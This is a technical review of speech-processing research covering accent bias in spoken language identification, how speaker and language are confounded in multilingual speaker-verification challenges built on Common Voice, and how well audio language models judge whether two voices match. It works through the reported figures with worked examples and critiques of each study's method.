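*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) reports how MMS-LID-4017 handles three collections of L2 English. The model labelled only 14% of the clips as English in *Svarah* (2023), which has 117 speakers from 65 places in India, compared with 57% in L2-ARCTIC and 93% in ALLSSTAR, whose speakers had 17 first languages. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a language related to it or in contact with it, such as Punjabi or Telugu for Hindi speakers and Catalan for Spanish speakers. "In contact with" is a broad category in India, where it could cover a great many languages.

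Their remedy leaves the encoder and the original classifier unchanged. They take native English and native speech in the speakers' first languages, both from FLEURS, and fit a separate linear classifier that distinguishes English from the rest. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction u in the space of the encoder's output vectors. They hypothesize that an L2 accent moves English along u towards the L1, so they remove the component along u from a recording's vector x before the original classifier labels the recording.

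The formula follows from two requirements. The correction should move x only along u, so x' = x − cu for some number c, and nothing should remain along u, so u·x' = 0. Substituting gives u·x − c(u·u) = 0. Since u has length 1, u·u = 1 and c = u·x. Hence

x' = x − (u·x)u

Take an invented example with two dimensions, in which u = (0.6, 0.8) and the frozen classifier says "English" when the second number is below zero and "Hindi" when it is above. Hindi-accented English sits at x = (2, 1), so the classifier says Hindi. The component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and removing it gives

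x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The second number is now negative and the label changes to English. The native recordings keep their labels:

| Recording | Before | u·x | After | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | English | English |
| Hindi-accented English | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | Hindi | English |
| Native Hindi | (1, 3) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | Hindi | Hindi |

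Deleting the direction u, which separates English from Hindi, leaves native speakers of both correctly labelled here because the two languages also differ at right angles to u. Accented English is on the English side of that second difference, so it is labelled as English. The direction u need not run straight from one native recording to the other, because a fitted separator also depends on how recordings scatter around each. If u had been (0, 1), the second number in every vector would have become zero and the classifier could no longer have told the languages apart. The real vectors have over a thousand dimensions, which leaves more room for other differences.

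Kim and colleagues tested the method on five versions of MMS-LID. The share of L2 clips labelled as English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and by 17 to 24 points on L2-ARCTIC, and hardly changed on ALLSSTAR, where there was little to correct. Results for native speakers in the FLEURS test set barely changed, which suggests that the method did not simply make the models label more speech as English. That would also have raised the L2 scores, but more native Hindi would have been mislabelled as English.

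As a control, removing 20 random directions brought no improvement. This is a weak test because, in a space of a thousand dimensions, a random direction carries on average a thousandth of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A harder comparison would have been to remove a direction that separates two unrelated languages, or one along which recordings vary just as much.

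The method requires no L2 speech, but its users must know in advance that English is the language to protect and which first languages the speakers are likely to have. A helpline in Mumbai could meet those conditions. An international line that also receives L2 French and L2 Arabic would need more directions. Its operators would have to choose which ones to remove before knowing the language being spoken, or remove them all and risk deleting differences that the classifier needs. Kim and colleagues tested the method only on English.

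### Accent or recording conditions

Recording conditions can do similar damage without any change of accent, as the codec test by Derrida and colleagues showed. In *Cross-Corpora Language Recognition*, Dey, Saha and Sahidullah (2021) report an error rate that more than tripled on a second collection of Indian languages. They found that the two collections differed markedly in average spectrum and noise level. In the contest described in *SIGTYP 2021 Shared Task* (Salesky, Abdullah and colleagues, 2021), the training data came largely from a single speaker per language, and systems that scored above 95% on similar recordings did badly on new speakers in new settings. Bafna and Wiesner had the same problem with accented Arabic, Spanish and Chinese telephone calls from a NIST evaluation. All their models performed so poorly on these calls that the researchers could see no effect of accent.

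The clearest evidence that accent affects language identification comes from Estonian. Kukk and Alumäe used a corpus in which 20 native and 185 L2 speakers recorded the same kinds of material in a studio. XLS-R identified 99.6% of the native speech and 51.8% of the L2 speech as Estonian. Because the recording conditions matched, microphones are unlikely to explain the 48-point gap. Accuracy was also lower for speakers who rated their own Estonian as weaker. In English, Kukk and Alumäe compared two similar collections and found a smaller gap, with 87.6% accuracy on CMU Arctic (native) and 74.6% on L2-ARCTIC. However, CMU Arctic includes a speaker with a distinctive Indian accent, for whom accuracy was only 35%.

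The results of Kim and colleagues are harder to interpret because their native English comes from FLEURS and not from the accented collections. *Svarah* mixes reading with spontaneous conversation, while FLEURS contains only reading. Kim and colleagues explain the order of the three accented collections by strength of accent, which they estimate from the probabilities Whisper assigns to its transcripts. The average negative log-probability per token was 1.80 for *Svarah*, 1.51 for L2-ARCTIC and 1.03 for ALLSSTAR, against 0.90 for native English in FLEURS. But noise, hesitations and unfamiliar place names also make a transcript less probable. Hindi speakers appear in all three collections, so comparing results for them alone would at least hold the first language constant.

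The direction u may also reflect recording conditions. If the English speakers in FLEURS used different rooms or equipment from the speakers of Indian languages, a classifier that separates the two groups will use that difference too. Removing u would then partly correct for where a recording was made. This could apply to *Svarah*, where accent and place of recording are correlated, but is less plausible for L2-ARCTIC, where speakers of six first languages are part of one collection.

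Even after the correction, many errors remain. The reported range of gains implies that MMS-LID-4017 labels between 65% and 85% of the *Svarah* clips as English, so at least 15% are still wrong. Some errors may come from noise and conversational speech. Others may come from accent, since Tamil and Punjabi accents presumably shift English in different ways and a single direction cannot undo both completely.

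A fine-tuning experiment points more towards accent. In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Speech*, Patra, Sah and Jyothi (2026) fine-tuned MMS-LID-126 on just 80 clips of accented English and tested it on 3,136 recordings that mix Hindi and English. The original model ranked Hindi and English as its top two languages in 509 recordings. This rose to 915 after training on Hindi-accented English and to 864 after training on Bengali-accented clips from *Svarah*. Training on US-accented clips raised it only to 514, so training on more English is not enough by itself.

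The benefit also carried over to different recordings. Patra and colleagues score English by averaging 1 divided by its rank, so a score of 1 means that English always comes first. Training on one collection of Indian English raised the score there from 0.47 to 0.99, and on Indian English in Common Voice from 0.76 to 0.96. A model that had only learned the first collection's microphones should not have improved so much on the second. But with 400 clips of accented English instead of 80, the score for English on recordings of pure Hindi rose from 0.18 to 0.52, when ideally it would be close to zero.

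Recording native speakers of American English in the same places, with the same equipment and tasks, could help separate the remaining errors on *Svarah* caused by accent from those caused by the recordings. If MMS-LID also labelled their speech as Punjabi or Telugu, the recordings would be the cause, whereas accent would be the likelier cause if it labelled their speech as English.

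## Tests in which one speaker uses several languages

Speech from L2 speakers separates accent from language, but L2-ARCTIC, like most speech collections, records each person in only one language. A model can then use either the speaker or the language as a clue to the other. If a collection has one Finnish speaker and fifty English speakers, a system that recognises Finnish can match the Finn's recordings without comparing voices, and a language identifier that recognises the Finn's voice can label the recordings "Finnish" without having learned anything about the language. Recording each speaker in several languages removes this overlap, because a test can then vary speaker and language independently.

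### Four kinds of trial in TidyVoice

*TidyVoice* takes its speakers from Common Voice, where 4,907 client IDs had recordings in more than one language. It uses a speaker verification model to compare the voices under each ID across languages, and excludes 433 IDs (about 9%) that probably covered more than one person. The remaining 4,474 speakers provide 457 hours of speech in 40 languages. For the 2026 challenge, the organisers set aside 808 of these speakers for development and added 2,200 others for the final test, which includes 38 new languages.

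The development list has two million target trials within a single language and two million across languages, plus four million non-target trials of each type. Since the two recordings share a language in half of the target trials and half of the non-target trials, a program that detects only language would do no better than chance on the whole list. Each type of target can also be scored against each type of non-target. The table gives the EERs that Farhadipour and colleagues report for the challenge baseline, a ResNet-34 that they fine-tuned on the TidyVoice training speakers. The last column gives the EER that a perfect language detector with no information about voices would get.

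| Target pairs | Non-target pairs | Baseline | Language detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% | 0% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% | 50% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% | 50% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% | 100% |

In the first row, language and voice lead to the same answer. In each of the two middle rows, the languages either match in every pair or differ in every pair, so language cannot separate targets from non-targets. In the last row, the two cues conflict, because the system has to accept one person who speaks Spanish and then Catalan, and reject two people who both speak Spanish.

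If the baseline's scores were independent of language, all four EERs would be about the same. Farhadipour and colleagues conclude from the gap between 0.88% and 5.19% that the system relies on language. It clearly relies much more on the voice, since 5.19% is far below 100%.

A rough calculation shows how much language matters. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The EER then depends only on D, the distance between the average target score and the average non-target score in standard deviations:

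EER = Φ(−D/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. From top to bottom, the baseline's EERs correspond to distances of 4.7, 4.2, 3.8 and 3.3. Sharing a language therefore raises the score of two recordings from different speakers by about one standard deviation, nearly a quarter of the effect of sharing a speaker. It raises the score of two recordings from the same speaker by about half a standard deviation.

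Some of this may reflect how similar the voices really are. Two native speakers of Catalan may share an accent as well as a language, and one person may use a different pitch in each language. The effect on true matches may also come partly from a change of session, if someone recorded Spanish one evening and Catalan months later on another computer. A change of session does not explain the larger effect on pairs of different speakers, because they rarely share a session in any language.

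### The same people in Spanish and a second language

Comparing error rates between languages usually means comparing different people too. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, therefore tested the same bilingual speakers in both languages. They fine-tuned a multilingual HuBERT encoder on 1,000 recordings in one language, added 1,000 more in the same language or another one, and compared the improvements:

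transfer = improvement from the other language ÷ improvement from the same language

A value of 1 means the other language helped just as much, and a negative value means it made verification worse. The table shows how far the transfer values for each pair of languages were from 1 overall, so an entry of 0 would mean the choice of training language made no difference.

| Spanish with | Bilingual speakers | Usual test | Same speakers |
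|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 21 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| Catalan | 300 | 0.801 | 0.575 |
| Basque | 64 | 1.411 | 1.552 |
| Portuguese | 40 | 2.154 | 1.469 |

Using the same speakers reduced the deviation by 28% to 40% for the three Romance languages but increased it slightly for Basque. Buitrago and Hernando conclude that differences between speakers explain part of the problem but that language is the main cause. The Catalan results, from 300 speakers, support this. The Galician figure is less certain, and random errors in the transfer values also count as deviation from 1.

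They also averaged each person's embeddings in each language and measured how far the average moved between languages. It moved least between Spanish and Galician (0.425) and most between Spanish and Portuguese (0.785). The average cosine between two people's shifts was 0.421 for Portuguese, so many of the shifts were in a similar direction, but only 0.026 for Galician, where the shifts had almost no direction in common.

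Individual microphones are unlikely to cause a shift that many people share, so the Portuguese result is good evidence of an effect of language. The Galician shifts could come from differences between recording sessions, which a comparison of two sessions in the same language would have measured. The distinction also matters in practice, because a system can remove a shared shift from everyone's embeddings at once, but not one that differs from person to person.

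In *Towards Language-Agnostic Speaker Verification* (2026), the same two researchers compared four speaker verification architectures and found that some handled a change of language substantially better than others.

### Removing language from speaker scores

The 2026 challenge attracted 42 teams, and 29 of them beat the baseline on the main list. On the TidyVoice Challenge leaderboard, the winner has an EER of 1.39% on the main list and 1.95% on the list with only unseen languages, compared with 9.06% and 11.60% for the baseline. The leaderboard lists the winner only by number, but several other teams have described their methods.

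Adversarial training adds a classifier that learns to name the language from the speaker embedding. The classifier trains normally, but its training signal reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder changes in ways that make the language harder to recognise. In effect, the encoder minimises

speaker loss − λ × language loss

where λ sets how much weight the language gets. The danger is that this also removes useful information about the voice. If most of the Basque speakers in the training data happened to have deep voices, pitch would help to predict Basque, and the encoder would be under pressure to discard pitch.

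In *Dual-LoRA*, the third-placed team (Shangguan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by training the same classifier on a second embedding made specifically for language. The classifier should then learn real signs of language and not just traits that correlate with it in the training data. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary adversarial training with a very small weight.

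Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and corrects its output. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, took speakers recorded in at least two languages, subtracted each person's average embedding in one language from their average in another, and found the 30 directions in which these differences vary most. The method then removes those directions from every embedding, as Kim and colleagues did with a single direction for accented English. This can also remove other differences between a person's recordings in two languages, such as a change of microphone.

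A still simpler method subtracts a language score from the speaker score. *Subtract to Clean, Add to Enrich* (Farhadipour, 2026) combines this with changes to the embeddings. In an invented example, two recordings of one person, one in Spanish and one in Catalan, get a speaker score of 0.55, while recordings of two strangers speaking Spanish get 0.60. If the pairs' language similarity scores are 0.2 and 0.9 respectively, subtracting a fifth of each from the speaker scores gives 0.51 and 0.42, which puts the true match first.

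The table shows each method's effect on the overall EER for the development data.

| Method | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Shangguan and colleagues) | 1.25% | 0.96% |
| Adversarial training with a language embedding (Shangguan and colleagues) | 1.25% | 0.91% |
| Adversarial training (Li and colleagues) | 0.950% | 0.937% |
| Adversarial training (Hosseini-Kivanani) | 2.97% | 4.39% |
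| Removing 30 directions (Hosseini-Kivanani) | 2.70% | 2.18% |
| Subtracting a language score (Farhadipour) | 3.01% | 2.20% |

Adversarial training can make a system worse overall, as Hosseini-Kivanani's version did, even though it narrowed the relative gap between the easiest and hardest pairings. One reason may be that its weight on the language loss was much larger than Li and colleagues'. This cannot be the only reason, since Shangguan and colleagues also used a large weight and got a clear improvement. They froze the pretrained network and trained only small added matrices, which may have preserved what the network had already learned about voices.

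Much of the language information remained in the speaker embeddings even after adversarial training. A probe identified the language from the embedding 72.71% of the time without adversarial training, 55.03% with ordinary adversarial training and 49.02% with the extra language embedding. Always answering "English" would be right only about 23% of the time on the development recordings. The extra embedding lowered the EER by only 0.01 to 0.09 points across three networks, so most of the benefit came from ordinary adversarial training.

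For all four pairings, Shangguan and colleagues compare only their complete system with the official baseline, which uses a different and much smaller network.

| Target pairs | Non-target pairs | Baseline | Dual-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% | 0.22% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% | 0.40% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% | 1.19% |
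| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% | 1.62% |

The EER within one language fell from 2.97% to 1.19%. But the same rough calculation as before suggests that sharing a language still raises the score of two strangers by about 1.1 standard deviations, no less than in the baseline. When both recordings are of the same person, the score now rises by about 5.3 standard deviations instead of 4.2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better recognition of voices, and a smaller part from how the system handles one person's change of language.

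Hosseini-Kivanani reports that removing the 30 directions helped in all four pairings, including those within one language. However, Hosseini-Kivanani describes finding the directions, and choosing how many to remove, on the same development recordings used for the comparison. The relative improvement was 19% on those recordings but only 6% on the main final list, where the EER fell from 8.92% to 8.40%. Hosseini-Kivanani ranks the system at the top of the leaderboard, but the official results list that score in 28th place. On the development data, the minDCF rose from 0.64 to 0.73, so the method would not suit a bank that can tolerate very few false acceptances.

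Subtracting a language score carried over much better. According to the results released with Farhadipour's model *TidyVoice WPT + Dual-Path Fusion (Odyssey 2026)*, the subtraction lowered the EER from 8.27% to 6.07% on the main final list and from 9.54% to 7.48% on unseen languages. The results do not separate the four pairings. The method should do little harm when all pairs share a language, because it then takes about the same amount from every score. It should do harm when language helps separate true matches from impostors, as it might at a bank whose customers always call in Welsh and whose impostors do not.

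### Why the final test was harder

Error rates roughly tripled between the development data and the final test, both for the baseline and for Shangguan and colleagues' combined system, which went from 0.73% to 2.43%. The conflict between voice and language explains little of this increase. With Hosseini-Kivanani's correction, even the easiest of the four pairings on the main list had an EER of 6.77%, not far below the 8.93% for the hardest.

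The pattern partly reversed on languages the system had not trained on. When the different-speaker pairs shared a language, the EER was 13.33% if the same-speaker pairs also shared a language and 12.89% if they did not. Changing language no longer made a speaker harder to recognize, but different speakers who shared a language still caused many errors. The system may have been poor at telling voices apart in unseen languages, or the new recordings may have contained more noise or wrong speaker labels.

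Training on more speakers can help even when each speaks only one language. In *TidyVoice*, the larger ResNet-293 had an EER of 3.89% on the multilingual development trials before fine-tuning, 3.72% after training on about 3,700 multilingual speakers, and 1.65% after training on about 141,600 monolingual ones. With roughly 40,000 English speakers to tell apart, the network gains little from recognizing English and has to learn differences between voices. Because the monolingual set is so much larger, the comparison doesn't show that multilingual speakers are worse training data.

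### TidyLang and the opposite shortcut

The TidyLang Challenge uses the same kind of data to test whether language recognition relies on the speaker. Each volunteer recorded between two and ten languages, so a network cannot identify the language just by recognising a voice from its training data. The challenge has two tasks: identifying the 35 known languages and verifying the 40 unseen ones.

*Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (Fang, He and Jiang, 2026) compares its own systems with the baseline, a wav2vec 2.0 Large encoder with a small network on top. The table also includes the winning results of Olev and Alumäe, whose abstract gives no micro accuracy.

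| System | Macro accuracy | Micro accuracy | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.25% | 75.76% | 34.70% |
| XLS-R with margin loss | 65.71% | 81.63% | not tested |
| ECAPA-TDNN with margin loss | 85.95% | 90.96% | 17.08% |
| ECAPA-TDNN with revised margin loss | 85.91% | 91.73% | 16.39% |
| Olev and Alumäe | 96.8% | not given | 3.1% |

The baseline's macro accuracy is 35 points below its micro accuracy, so it must do well on a few common languages and badly on many others. The margin loss adds a fixed angle between a recording's vector and the reference vector for the correct language, which must still come out closest. The revised version focuses on wrong languages that come too close. But the baseline also has a margin loss, so the loss cannot explain why Fang and colleagues did so much better. Their choice of encoder mattered most, because replacing XLS-R with ECAPA-TDNN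 under the same loss added 20 points of macro accuracy.

Their ECAPA-TDNN was pretrained to identify the 107 languages of VoxLingua107. The TidyLang Challenge rules for this part of the contest forbid training on VoxLingua but allow pretrained models, so the system could still benefit from labelled VoxLingua speech. If some of the 40 "unseen" languages are among the 107, its verification score overstates how well it handles languages it was not trained on.

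The winning system uses a large language model to compare several automatic transcripts of the enrolment speech and the test recording and determine whether they are in the same language. It adapts the model's instructions to the acoustic difficulty of the enrolment speech, and combines the model's output with acoustic evidence. Transcripts discard most of what distinguishes one voice or microphone from another, which probably helps when the same person speaks two languages. Transcripts can be useful even if no recogniser supports the language, as long as its words produce similar misspellings each time. The language model may also have been trained on text in many of the test languages, so these languages may not be entirely unseen.

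*Speaker-Aware Language Verification Based on Attentive Pooling, Mixture of Experts* (Penagarikano, Rodriguez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) uses speaker information instead of trying to remove it. The system estimates the probability that the same person is speaking in two recordings, and uses it to weight two language comparisons, one trained for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. This makes sense because a given similarity between recordings is weaker evidence of a shared language when the voice is also the same.

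An overall EER does not show how much any of these systems still depends on the speaker. Measuring that would require the same breakdown as in TidyVoice, where the hardest comparison is between trials with two people speaking the same language and trials with one person speaking two languages. A program that recognised only voices would get all of these trials wrong.

### What Common Voice leaves uncontrolled

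Volunteers both record and check the speech in Common Voice (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019, *Common Voice*). Nobody verifies who is speaking, so a family might share an account, with a mother reading in Ukrainian and her son in English. Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025) set out to measure and reduce such mixing in *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*.

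The cleaning procedure for TidyVoice removed IDs if many of their cross-language pairs had a similarity below 0.2, a looser limit than the 0.4 used for recordings in the same language. Relatives who share an ID and have similar voices could pass this check. The check could also remove real bilinguals whose voices seem to change a lot between languages. The procedure compares recordings only within an ID, so it would not find one person with two accounts, and recordings from those accounts could then appear as a non-target pair.

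All the speech is read aloud, which Farhadipour and colleagues see as an advantage because it keeps the style constant while the language changes. But the style is not fully constant, because someone may read fluently in a first language and haltingly in a second. People who switch languages in conversation may also sound different from how they do when reading. A volunteer's accent can persist across languages, which is a legitimate clue to who is speaking but can mislead a language identifier.

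The speaker test could be too easy if people record all their languages on the same microphone. If someone records Spanish and Catalan on the same laptop in the same room, a system can link the two recordings by their background. In *TidyLang*, using one microphone for several languages is useful because a system can't then tell those languages apart by the microphone. It is unclear how many volunteers use only one device. *End-to-End Speech Recognition from Federated Acoustic Models* (2021) found more acoustic variation within one Common Voice client than within one reader in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and suggests that volunteers may use different places and devices.

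When a language has few speakers in the data, a test can again confound the speaker with the language. Slator's *Google Flags Serious Data Quality Issues in Public Multilingual Speech Datasets* reports that a Google study found short, repetitive recordings and few speakers in many language subsets of public collections, including Common Voice. In the evaluation data for the two challenges, the Mozilla Data Collective lists 120 speakers and 7,180 recordings for Ukrainian, but one speaker and 12 recordings for Cantonese. Because all the Cantonese recordings share one voice, a system that recognised the speaker would appear to have recognised the language.

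## Asking audio language models whether two voices match

An audio language model outputs text rather than the similarity score that a specialist network gives for two recordings. To test one on speaker verification, researchers have to decide how to present the recordings, what to ask about them, and how to turn the answer into a score. Depending on these choices, the same model can perform well above chance or well below it. Most published tests are zero-shot, meaning the model gets no extra training for the task.

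### Two files or one

Ren and colleagues presented pairs of recordings to three open models in four ways: as two separate files, joined end to end, joined with a second of silence in between, and overlaid so that both voices played at once. They asked whether the speakers were the same or different when the recordings were separate or overlaid, and how many speakers there were when the recordings were joined.

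The table averages their published accuracies over 11 conditions, such as same-sex pairs, different devices and short clips. In each condition, half of the pairs match, so guessing gives 50%.

| Presentation | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Step-Audio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two files | 56.2% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Joined | 60.9% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Joined with silence | 60.0% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Overlaid | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.9% |

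Joining the recordings helped all three models. With separate files, Step-Audio 2 scored exactly 50% in six conditions, probably because it gave the same answer to every pair. Adding silence to the joined recordings lowered accuracy in 20 of the 33 combinations of model and condition and raised it in 11, which doesn't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that joining with silence works best. The reason joining helps is also unclear. A single file may be easier to process, or counting speakers may be easier than comparing them.

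No audio language model did well under any of these set-ups. The highest accuracy was 74.3%, for Kimi-Audio on joined clips of over six seconds each. ECAPA-TDNN reached 95.6% in the same condition. When the device, the distance from the microphone or the dialect varied, the three models scored between 50% and 58% on recordings joined with silence, while ECAPA-TDNN scored between 88% and 95%.

### From an answer to a score

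The simplest method is to ask a Yes/No question and count the correct answers. This gives one miss rate and one false acceptance rate, with no threshold to adjust. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) added a third answer for synthetic voices, and two untrained models got 27.71% and 43.75% of the pairs right.

To get a finer score, Thebaud and colleagues prompted the model to describe each speaker's gender, accent, tone, prosody and speech rate, and then to answer Yes or No. They also asked it to state its confidence as a number from 0 (certainly different people) to 100 (certainly the same person), which they used as the score. This method works even when outsiders can access only a model's text output.

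However, none of the models used more than 16 different numbers, so many pairs tied. Some answers contained no usable number, and Thebaud and colleagues left those pairs out of the EER. A model might also answer "No, 95", with the number expressing confidence that the speakers differ, and this would count as a near-certain match.

If the model's internal probabilities are available, the score can come from them instead. Before writing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Li and colleagues join the two recordings A and B with a second of silence, add a question q, and calculate

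s = log P(Yes | A, B, q) − log P(No | A, B, q)

The score depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.02 and No 0.01, and the rest goes to words such as "The", the score is log 2, or about 0.69. In *CoLMbo-SV*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2026) use the same idea with longer answers, comparing the probabilities of "Same speaker" and "Different speakers" as conclusions to a written report.

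This score resembles the log-likelihood ratio that NIST requires, but it compares the probabilities of two words, so any general tendency of the model to answer Yes affects it. Li and colleagues therefore caution that the score is not necessarily calibrated.

Qwen2-Audio is an extreme case. On Vox1-O, it answered Yes to every pair, at least to the precision of the published figures. Half of the pairs match, so its accuracy is 50%. But its token scores give an EER of 33.39%, because the probability of Yes tends to be higher when the voices match.

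Suppose the model gives Yes a probability of 0.97 and No a probability of 0.03 for one pair, and 0.90 and 0.10 for another. It answers Yes both times, but the scores are 3.48 and 2.20, so a threshold of 3 would accept only the first pair. With the threshold at the EER point, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy would rise from 50% to about 67%. Finding that threshold requires labelled pairs, which someone who just asks the model a question doesn't have.

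For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the token scores matter much less. The model answered Yes to 61.0% of the target pairs and 27.5% of the non-target pairs. With these answers alone, accepting some of the rejected pairs at random would equalise the two error rates at 35.0%. Using the token scores lowers this only to 32.03%. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that coarse confidence numbers could explain the poor results in their test, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has much finer scores and its EER is still above 30%.

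### Results on VoxCeleb

In March 2026, Thebaud and colleagues published results for six models that output their confidence. The first three columns of figures are EERs. The last two show how often the answer lacked a usable decision and confidence, and how often the model was correct when it gave a speaker's sex.

| Model | Vox1-O | Vox1-E | Vox1-H | Unusable answers | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
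| GPT-4o audio | 22.62% | 21.88% | 38.91% | 0.05% | 97.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 32.90% | 31.00% | 31.51% | 76.23% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15% | 37.09% | 47.55% | 16.56% | 91.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.01% | 34.83% | 45.43% | 0.68% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 43.58% | 43.02% | 43.93% | 16.12% | never named |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | 45.64% | 44.26% | 0.38% | 92.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.96% | none | not asked |

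GPT-4o audio did best on Vox1-O, with an EER about 25 times that of ECAPA-TDNN. On Vox1-H, where both speakers in every non-target pair have the same sex and nationality, its EER was about 40 times as high. (Peng and colleagues report 1.87% for ECAPA-TDNN on Vox1-H, about twice the figure in the table, but the gap is enormous either way.)

Audio Flamingo 3 gave a usable answer for only a quarter of the pairs. Its rankings, second on Vox1-O and first on Vox1-H, are based on those pairs alone. If the missing answers counted as guesses, its EER on Vox1-O would be about 46%.

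In October 2026, Li and colleagues published zero-shot EERs based on token probabilities. The last row of the table gives the EERs that a perfect detector of speakers' sex would get.

| Model | Vox1-O | Vox1-E | Vox1-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.03% | 31.53% | 44.70% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 33.39% | 32.72% | 45.98% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 62.26% | 62.90% | 57.17% |
| Perfect sex detector | about 34% | about 34% | 50% |

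The two Qwen models do only slightly better than the sex detector on all three lists. They may not recognise sex perfectly and may use other cues, but the figures suggest that they do little detailed comparison of voices. The minDCF was 1.000 for all three models on every list, so when only 1% of the trials are targets, no threshold made them more useful than rejecting every trial.

The wording of the prompts is unlikely to be the main reason for this pattern. Thebaud and colleagues' prompt lists gender first among the traits to consider, which might encourage a model to rely on it, but both Qwen models still did much worse on Vox1-H with Li and colleagues' prompt, which mentions no traits.

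GPT-4o audio must use more than the speakers' sex to compare voices, because its EER on Vox1-H is well below 50%. Accent may account for part of its advantage. If its scores followed bell curves and it never confused a man with a woman, its performance on Vox1-H would imply an EER of about 26% or 27% on Vox1-E. The actual figure is 21.88%, perhaps because the speakers in a Vox1-E pair can also differ in nationality.

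Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, usually names the speaker's sex correctly, but its EER is no better on the lists with mixed-sex pairs than on Vox1-H. If its 92.2% accuracy applies to each recording separately and its errors are independent, a program that only checked whether the model's two sex labels agreed would have an EER of about 37% on Vox1-E, compared with 45.64% using the model's own confidence. So the model can identify the speakers' sex, which would settle many of the pairs, but makes little use of it in its verdict.

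### When the answers point the wrong way

In the test by Li and colleagues, Kimi-Audio's EERs are above 50% on all three lists. Vox1-E and Vox1-H each have more than half a million pairs, so chance does not explain this. The model tends to score pairs of recordings from different speakers higher than pairs from the same speaker.

Its Yes/No answers show the same reversal, with Yes more frequent when the voices differed more. On Vox1-H it answered Yes to 42% of the target pairs and 56% of the non-target pairs. On Vox1-E it answered Yes to 67% of the non-target pairs. If its rate for same-sex non-target pairs was also 56% there, it must have answered Yes to about 78% of the male-female pairs.

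Ren's test used the same version of Kimi-Audio and also joined the recordings with a second of silence, but asked how many speakers there were. The model was right on 70.2% of same-sex pairs from VoxCeleb1, compared with 42.9% of the pairs in Vox1-H when it was asked the Yes/No question from Li and colleagues. The two sets of pairs are not identical, but most of the 27-point gap probably comes from the change in question. Scoring pairs by the model's stated confidence gave EERs of about 43% to 44% on all three lists.

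Reversing Kimi-Audio's scores is therefore an unreliable remedy, because it may help with one question and do harm with another.

### Hume's 200 pairs

The voice AI company Hume AI published a smaller test in July 2026 that included newer models. Ayllon and colleagues wanted to know which models could be trusted to judge whether synthetic speech keeps a speaker's voice. They tested the models on 100 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 100 pairs from different speakers, all drawn from a speech dataset labeled for emotion.

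| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| TitaNet Large | 89.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 88.0% |
| WavLM trained for speaker verification | 81.5% |
| Best audio language model, two files | 69.0% |
| Best audio language model, one joined file | 73.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best audio language model when the two clips were joined into one file with a beep between them. The specialist networks were not tested on the joined files because they need separate recordings.

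With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on 69.0% is about 6 points. The specialists' lead is too large to be chance, but the four-point gap between the two formats is only eight pairs and could easily be chance. The 69.0% is also somewhat inflated because it is the best score from more than a dozen models. A system that identified each speaker's sex perfectly, and used nothing else, would get 75% if half of the different-speaker pairs combined a man with a woman.

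Even the specialist networks made far more errors than they do on VoxCeleb. Emotional speech is harder to match, as Kamel and colleagues found with acted recordings. Accuracy also depends on each network's threshold, which would not affect an equal error rate (EER).

### Recognising traits without recognising the person

SpeakerCard-1M helps to show where the models' abilities run out. Besides its trait test, in which a model picks one of two descriptions of a voice, it has a harder near-miss test. There the wrong description comes from another speaker of the same sex, age band and accent, whose voice differs in pitch or timbre. Guessing gives 50% in both tests. Peng and colleagues report these accuracies:

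| Model | Sex | Age | Pitch | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 97.76% | 80.93% | 69.59% | 55.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.73% | 75.18% | 74.74% | 53.41% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 97.45% | 67.45% | 70.27% | 51.90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.41% | 84.40% | 76.99% | 51.72% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 94.59% | 56.06% | 55.26% | 50.05% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 53.97% | 52.99% | 49.20% | 49.77% |
| GPT audio mini | 87.50% | 71.41% | 70.26% | 49.32% |
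| Kimi-Audio-7B | 94.90% | 64.44% | 65.07% | 48.58% |
| Audio-text model of Peng and colleagues | 95.93% | 93.33% | 88.66% | 72.53% |

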